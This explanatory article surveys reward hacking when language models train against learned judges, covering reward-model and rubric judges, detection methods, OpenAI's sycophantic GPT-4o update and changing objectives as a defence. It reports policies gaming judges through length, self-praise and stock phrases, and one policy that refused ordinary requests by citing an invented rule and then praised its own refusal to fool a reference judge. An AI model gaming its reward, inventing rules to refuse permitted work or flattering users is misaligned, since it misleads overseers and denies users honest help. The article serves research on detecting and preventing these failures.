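# Reward hacking of learned judges of open-ended text, and changing the objective as a defence

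## How models are trained on learned judges of open-ended text

Reward hacking can occur whenever developers train an AI system on a score that stands in for what they want. The score rises, but what it is meant to measure does not improve. In language models, this has become a practical obstacle to training on open-ended writing such as medical advice, explanation, counselling and fiction. No program can check such writing, so developers have a second model score it, and the model in training learns to exploit the second model's weaknesses as well as meet its standards. One family of defences changes the scoring during training, in the hope that the model cannot benefit from any one weakness for long. Whether this can work depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

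In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Researchers call such rewards verifiable. Medical advice and explanations of a research field have no such ground truth (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Fiction is even less constrained, since one prompt can inspire countless valid stories (Fein, Russo and colleagues, *LitBench*, 2026). For counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about model responses even with a shared, calibrated scoring guide.

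Quality is still not arbitrary, and Fein and colleagues also cite older psychology research that found high agreement among expert readers ranking prose and poetry. But training produces too many responses for experts to read. The runs of Baldo and colleagues used 512 responses at each of 200 training steps, about 100,000 in all, so a learned model scores them instead of a panel of clinicians. The model in training is the *policy*, each response sampled from it during training is a *rollout*, and any learned model whose score serves as the reward is a *judge*. Two kinds of judge are common.

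### Reward models

A reward model is a judge trained on pairwise human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and developers use many such picks to fit a language model that outputs a single number for any response. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the picks:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. Since σ(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that people will pick the first response 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. That loss is 0.20 if the person picked the first response and 1.70 if they picked the other, so confident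 mistakes cause the largest corrections.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early measurement of reward hacking in language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had to recentre every reward model's scores before comparing the models.

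Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, using upvotes as the record of preference. On 2,480 held-out pairs, the best reward models agreed with the human choice 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model they tried. Agreement was much weaker on machine-written stories, which are what a judge has to score during training. The researchers had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used the reward model to pick the best and worst of each batch, and asked 46 crowd workers to choose between the two. The workers chose the story the reward model had scored higher 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Part of the drop may be due to the switch from Reddit voters to crowd workers.

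### Rubrics

The other kind of judge is a general language model that receives a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt, and marks each criterion met or unmet. The reward is the weighted fraction met:

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric, short enough to score by hand, for a chemistry question. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how emulsifiers could change this. A policy might answer that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol because like dissolves like: ethanol is polar, benzene is not, and boric acid's hydroxyl groups form hydrogen bonds with ethanol.

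| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene | 5 | yes |
| Explains "like dissolves like" through polar ethanol and non-polar benzene | 5 | yes |
| Discusses the role of Ksp values, the solubility constants of ionic compounds | 4 | no |
| Explains how emulsifiers could modify solubility, with an example | 4 | no |
| Justifies the difference from the chemical properties of acid and solvents | 4 | yes |
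| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 1 | yes |
| Adds further examples or detail | 2 | no |

The answer earns 15 points out of 25, a reward of 0.60. (The original lists the ionic mistake with a weight of −1; a response usually earns the point for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding the mistake.) The reward depends on the choice of weights. In their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with a fixed value for each category of criterion, from 1.0 for "essential" down to 0.3 for "optional", and with those values the same answer would score 0.68. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1.

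Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so language models often write them. One model wrote the chemistry rubric from a reference answer, and the rubric repeated the question's misspelling of "emulsifiers" as "immulcifiers".

Judges also make errors when they apply a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared candidate judges with a panel of three stronger models, using answers from a policy that had not yet trained on the rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that several of these experiments use as the judge, differed from the panel on 24% of the science criteria. Most of its errors were lenient: on 19.8% of criteria it gave credit that the panel refused, and on 4.4% it refused credit that the panel gave. For a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. Lenient errors are more dangerous in training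 because a policy can learn to exploit them for reward.

People can read a rubric's standards, unlike those of a reward model. But as Baldo and colleagues argue, a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and human preferences can carry information that is hard to put into criteria. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

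### One step of training

Recent experiments with both kinds of judge mostly train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. In each step, the policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score to get that response's *advantage*. It then updates the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

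Four rollouts on the boric acid question might receive rewards of 0.60, 0.76, 0.40 and 0.80. The mean is 0.64, so the advantages are −0.04, +0.12, −0.24 and +0.16. Training makes the answer scored by hand above, at 0.60, slightly less likely because its reward is below the mean, even though nothing in it is wrong.

The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.157, which gives −0.25, +0.76, −1.52 and +1.02. Baldo and colleagues omit this step. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a group whose scores differ by 0.01 affects the policy as much as one whose scores differ by 0.5. Late in training, when most rollouts score near the top, small quirks of the judge may therefore determine what the policy learns.

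The basic form of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. If the rollout at 0.80 scored well because its chemistry was good, but it happened to open with a stock phrase, the update reinforces the phrase too. Over many prompts these effects should cancel out, unless the judge gives higher scores to responses with the phrase.

Many recipes add a brake, the *KL penalty*. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it compares the policy with a frozen copy, usually from before this training began. The policy then maximises

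average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ frozen copy)

where KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the frozen copy). If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was, that response contributes log 10, about 2.3. With β at 0.04 this costs 0.09 of reward, more than half the advantage of the best rollout above. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it chase the reward. The point of staying close, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, is that the reward model learned from responses in that region, and its scores are more trustworthy there.

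The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is good or bad. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that over a long training run the penalty can dominate the objective, so that the policy hardly changes. Its recipe addresses this by periodically replacing the frozen copy with a newer one. It also notes that several recent recipes drop the penalty.

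### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, or exploitation, means that the training score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Some narrower definitions require true performance to decline. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) uses a rising score with falling quality as the working sign of reward hacking, but adds that this misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without changing quality.

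A decomposition by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps to separate hacking from its lookalikes. They write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias depends on features of the response, such as its length or tone. Hacking occurs when training increases the average bias but not average true quality.

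A judge can be badly biased without any hacking. If it overrates every response by 10 points, it still ranks them all correctly. GRPO removes the 10 points when it subtracts the group mean, so training on this judge is the same as training on true quality. Wahi uses this example to show that inaccurate scores do no harm by themselves. The same is true if the judge overrates responses to some prompts and underrates responses to others, as long as the error is the same for every response to a given prompt.

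If a judge overrates every response by the same amount, its scores rise and fall with true quality. For example, if true quality at three checkpoints is 40, 55 and 50, a judge that always adds 10 points gives scores of 50, 65 and 60. If the training score instead climbs from 65 to 75 between the last two checkpoints, the overrating has grown from 10 points to 25, so the responses must have changed in a way that the judge overvalues.

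Noise is error unrelated to quality, and in a single training step it can give a rollout's advantage the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models noise as an independent, normally distributed error on each score in a group. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the rollout with a true advantage of +0.12 gets the wrong sign about one time in twelve, and the one at −0.04 about one time in three. These errors slow learning. Gao and colleagues calculated that when optimisation selects for high scores, and quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is, on average, real. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, so the gap between them widens even though quality does not fall. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than a decline in quality.

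When a policy really improves, the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score both rise. In a medical training run by Yang and colleagues, both scores rose for roughly the first 240 steps, which they interpreted as real improvement. Without the stronger judge's score, a rise in the training judge's score would fit improvement and hacking equally well.

### Reference judges

Telling the two apart requires a second measurement. A *reference judge*, which some papers call the "gold" judge, is a stronger judge, or a panel of them, that researchers use only to measure quality. They usually don't train on it because of its cost. The reference judge of Yang and colleagues cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps, on a separate set of prompts. Baldo and colleagues use an external benchmark for each task for the same purpose.

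A reference judge can be wrong. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that models that score text for training and models that score it for evaluation do the same job and have the same pitfalls. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders in medicine and science. Its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to criteria met and unmet. Human graders agree with one another about as well, so the panel is fairly reliable, but it still disagrees with any given expert fairly often. The reference is right by construction only in synthetic experiments, such as the one in which Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters and defined quality as its score.

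Constant errors in a reference judge do little harm because they shift its curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap between their two judges and look only at whether the curves diverge. They acknowledge that this cannot rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes, for example one whose scores become too low as the policy adopts a style that the judge penalizes. To guard against that, they also examined which criteria the training judge overcredited and how the policy's text had changed.

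Reward hacking is harder to detect when the reference judge makes the same mistake as the training judge, because both scores rise together and training appears to be going well. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their three panel members from different model families to make such shared errors less likely. But the panel still grades against the same rubric as the training judge, so neither lowers the policy's score for a flaw the rubric doesn't cover.

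## How a fixed judge is exploited

When a policy trains long enough against a judge that never changes, quality usually rises, levels off and then falls, while the training score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues measured this curve in 2022 and fitted a formula to it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then trained a policy against each smaller model.

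### The rise and fall of quality

The formula measures progress by how far the policy has moved instead of counting training steps. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the quality gained since the start of training, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge. A higher a makes quality rise faster, and a higher b makes it turn down sooner. At the peak the slope of the curve is zero:

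a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1, and d = exp(a/b − 1)

Putting this distance back into the formula gives a peak gain of b × exp(a/b − 1). For a judge with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at d = exp(1), or about 2.72, and the gain there is 1.36.

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
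| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The policy achieves nearly three quarters of the possible gain by d = 1. Beyond d = 7.39 it is worse than before training, but the training score would not reveal this, because in the experiments that score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

Small changes in b have a large effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.48 and raises the gain there to 1.79. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger reward models had a lower b and about the same a, so a policy could move further before quality fell. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference to the turning point, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

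Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, but it cannot hold right at the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Their formula for a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, passed a stricter test. In this method, the policy stays fixed and the judge picks the best of n responses. They settled on R(d) = d(a − bd) using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000.

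Normally distributed noise in the judge's scores cannot explain the fall in quality, since it slows the rise but does not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too. More prompts would therefore not fix the problem, because the fault is in what the judge measures.

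The amount of preference data limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a bound for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

quality gained ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. Training can do no better than find the best of those, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m).

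Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6 and a million support about 9.9, so ten times the data raises the ceiling on quality by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference, and found that the shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in quality. However, they selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

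Training against a rubric produces the same rise and fall in quality. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, quality declined after an early rise, while the training score climbed to 72%. Rubric scores can also be broken down by criterion, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to distinguish cases where the judge credits criteria that the response does not meet from cases where the rubric leaves out something that matters.

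### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). The runs were otherwise identical. Every 25 steps, the training judge and their panel of three stronger models graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics.

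Their measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 26 of those points, the rate is 65%. A credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

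With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's score gains came from credit that no panel member would have given. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Not all of the starting 39% should count as learned exploitation, because a lenient judge gives some false credits whatever the policy does. The increase from that level is better evidence, but the share can rise either because false credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. In both cases, the judge's score is becoming a worse guide.

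Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 25% to about 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the differences could be chance.

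Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model explain each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The criteria for the boric acid question can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks how emulsifiers could modify solubility, "with an example". The response gives the explanation without an example, and the judge credits it anyway.
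- **Treating something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a justification from the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents. The response calls ethanol the better solvent, and the judge fills in the missing reasons.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The criterion asks for the claim that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The response discusses the solubility of boric acid in general terms, and the judge accepts the topic in place of the claim.

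GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from the quirks of one model. The two judges may still make their mistakes on different responses, since two judges can both make errors on compound criteria and yet pass different answers.

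### Criteria that leave out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse writing. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the policy's answers from before and after medical training in which the strong judge supplied the reward. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not.

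The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be misleading, padded or subtly false. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice such as "consult a doctor" spread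 especially fast, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers made more factual claims and therefore more false ones, though the proportion of false claims was not clearly linked to how many presence criteria an answer met. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining with a better-balanced rubric.

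The judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions may have widened the gap, because they describe the difference between the trained and original policies fairly well. But they cannot explain why the number of false claims rose, and it is reasonable for a medical answer to lose marks for false claims.

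Using a stronger judge still reduced the loss of quality. In the scores from GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge.

The choice of reference can hide this fault completely. On HealthBench prompts, the policy's score under the benchmark's own rubrics rose by nearly half during training, but its average rating from judges without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench was an independent check on the training judge's mistakes but a much weaker check on the training rubrics, because it also gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain.

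### Detecting the turn without a reference judge

Because a reference panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign, the *self-internalization gap*, that uses only the policy and the rubrics.

At each checkpoint, the policy answers test prompts with the rubric in view, which it never sees during training. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are according to the same policy, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

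gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write as it would if it were given the criteria. When the gap stops shrinking, the policy has stopped learning to meet those criteria, regardless of how the score changes.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

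The method works because the rubric-guided answers are good to begin with. Before any training, the policy scored 75% with the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric, and 25% when it could not. Training never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The original policy could evidently produce most of the required content but lacked information about which content the rubric called for.

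The gap cannot detect a bad rubric, though, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original policy.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

Judges have many overlapping biases, and in an ordinary run it is difficult to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by planting biases of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

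training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a tone marked by phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a specific output format. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter policy, was trained with one planted bias at a time on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions.

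The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit the blessing tone in the instruction task or the special format in the health task, perhaps because those features almost never appeared there by chance. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as starting at the first step where the training score had clearly separated from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The starting point ranged from step 68 to step 478.

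To explain the spread, they measured how strongly each feature was associated with successful responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value of 1 means no association. With an odds ratio of 0.53, a feature found in 10% of unsuccessful responses would appear in about 5.6% of successful ones.

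| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of prompts, the policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature had a higher odds ratio. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a feature that tends to appear in good ones becomes more common along with them and starts to earn its bonus. If a feature tends to appear in bad responses, the bonus must first make up for their low scores. Six runs of one small policy are weak evidence for a general rule, but the order in which the policy found the biases stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

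How fast a bias spreads after the policy discovers it depends instead on whether the policy can easily produce the feature. When asked to, Qwen3-4B produced the words, the tone and the self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. Once hacking began, the format spread much more slowly than the other features. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and making the bonus smaller or larger had little effect on this.

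Response length seems to meet both conditions, since longer answers are easy to produce and, early in training, are often better. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call length the most common shortcut and trace it to human raters who take length as a sign of thoroughness. Policies trained on counselling and fiction have also learned to reuse template phrases.

The planted biases harmed the trained models. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. A general benchmark could miss this damage. After training on the instruction task, the policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare responses, while the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5. The CHERRL researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same habits.

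They also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of hacking by reading the training logs, without access to the clean scores. The best version compared early and late responses, which can reveal a shortcut that looks harmless in any single response. It then guessed what the shortcut was and searched for the point where it took hold. It detected all six cases, and its estimates missed the accepted range of onset steps by a total of only 11 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six.

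### Judges that reason before scoring

A more capable judge might resist exploitation by reasoning about each response before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores, which were on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the reference judge's.

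Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. A larger training judge allowed a higher peak in the reference score and delayed the collapse, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

As policies trained with the reasoning judges, their scores from both the training judge and the reference judge rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from one such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same pattern in all of them. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that prohibited it, added text to suggest that the response had ended, and then wrote a favourable assessment of its own refusal.

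The reference judge gave these responses high scores. Liu and colleagues had already written the judge's instructions to guard against manipulation, and it still gave high scores after they revised the instructions to target this trick. The trick also worked on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with a baseline model's. The policy won 89.6% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this result does not show whether the trick would work as well on another developer's model.

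Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict these results. On a fixed set of responses, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had an agreement score of 87.8 with the reference judge, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9. Yet the reference judge rated the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly and the one trained with the non-reasoning judge poorly. Giving the non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but its policies still collapsed. Such tests use responses that have not been optimised against the judge, so they are poor evidence of how it will behave once a policy has been optimised against it for a thousand steps.

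Imitating the reference judge's reasoning appears to have been essential. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that stage, the policies again got a high training score and a low reference score. This may be because a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the trained judge also exploits the reference judge. The experiment does not prove this, since the imitation also made the judges somewhat more accurate and may have helped in other ways.

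Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formula might fail once policies could actively manipulate a judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. In this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model manipulated a reference judge many times its size. The reference score rose with the training score, so the rise-and-fall curve never appeared, and the problem was found only by reading the responses.

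### OpenAI's sycophantic update

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy and good advice. The survey by Wang and colleagues explains it the same way as excessive length: people often prefer responses that support their views, so judges trained on their preferences reward agreement.

Reward hacking reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on April 25, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

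The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

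Adding a reasonable signal can do this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a frank response scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.40 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.90. On the main reward alone, training favours the frank response. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank response gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training now favours the flattering one, although neither judge has changed. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will push hardest on whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise, which would make the effect larger than the weights alone would produce.

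OpenAI did not publish its reward scores or the weights it used, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the user ratings. Still, the account shows that changing an objective can create an opportunity for exploitation as well as remove one.

The checks before release mostly missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The measures in those trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same user approval that had helped to train it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

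## The argument that a changing objective is harder to exploit

With a fixed judge, a shortcut that earns extra reward at one step of training earns it at every later step. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Changing the objective is meant to remove the extra reward before the shortcut becomes a habit.

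### What counts as a changing objective

An objective is *non-stationary* if the reward function changes during training, so that the same response to the same prompt can earn different rewards at different steps. Developers can change it deliberately in three ways:

- *Random variation* does not depend on what the policy does. In Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, each training step ignores a random part of every rubric and scores responses on the rest.
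- *Responsive variation* reacts to the policy's recent outputs. If a policy starts praising its own answers, developers might add a criterion that penalises self-praise.
- *Planned stages*, also called a curriculum, follow a set order or a rule about progress. A curriculum for an image model might reward correct structure first and fine detail later.

Some arrangements resemble a changing objective but leave the reward function unchanged. If developers average the scores of five judges and use that average throughout training, a given response always earns the same reward. New prompts don't change the function either, so a shortcut that works on most prompts keeps working. A response's advantage under GRPO can change from positive to negative as the rest of its group improves, but this happens because the policy has changed, not the objective.

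A judge can also drift without anyone intending it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case from virtual try-on, an image task in which a model edits a photo of a person to show them wearing a garment from another photo. In one run, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of photos and graded the results. It marked 11% of criteria as failed in the first five steps, 3% near step 40 and 19% at the end. The reward peaked near step 40, then fell to 0.160 below its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

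Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. The failure rate alone cannot establish this, because a separate count of errors suggests that the images also got somewhat worse after step 40. But if the judge did drift, that did not prevent reward hacking. The trained model tended to blur garment details, probably because smooth images passed the yes-or-no criteria more easily.

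### The four premises

The case for changing the objective on purpose rests on four premises:

1. A shortcut takes hold only after training has rewarded it over many updates.
2. The change withdraws that reward in time.
3. Real quality stays rewarded throughout.
4. Successive judges do not share the error.

If all four are true, each shortcut stops paying before it has spread, while good writing keeps earning reward and accumulates.

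### How much reward a shortcut needs

The best measurements for the first premise come from mathematics rather than open-ended text. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems where a language model judged whether the final answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so before this training they fine-tuned it on data that included small amounts of 14 such shortcuts.

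They then predicted which shortcut would take hold first from its *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses it should produce per step at the start of training:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), p is the share of the policy's responses that use the shortcut, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. If 2% of responses use a shortcut and the judge accepts 60% of those, the shortcut's exposure is about 3.1.

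Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the shortcut with the highest exposure took hold first. Shortcuts took hold after they had appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded responses. Halving a shortcut's exposure roughly doubled the time before it took hold.

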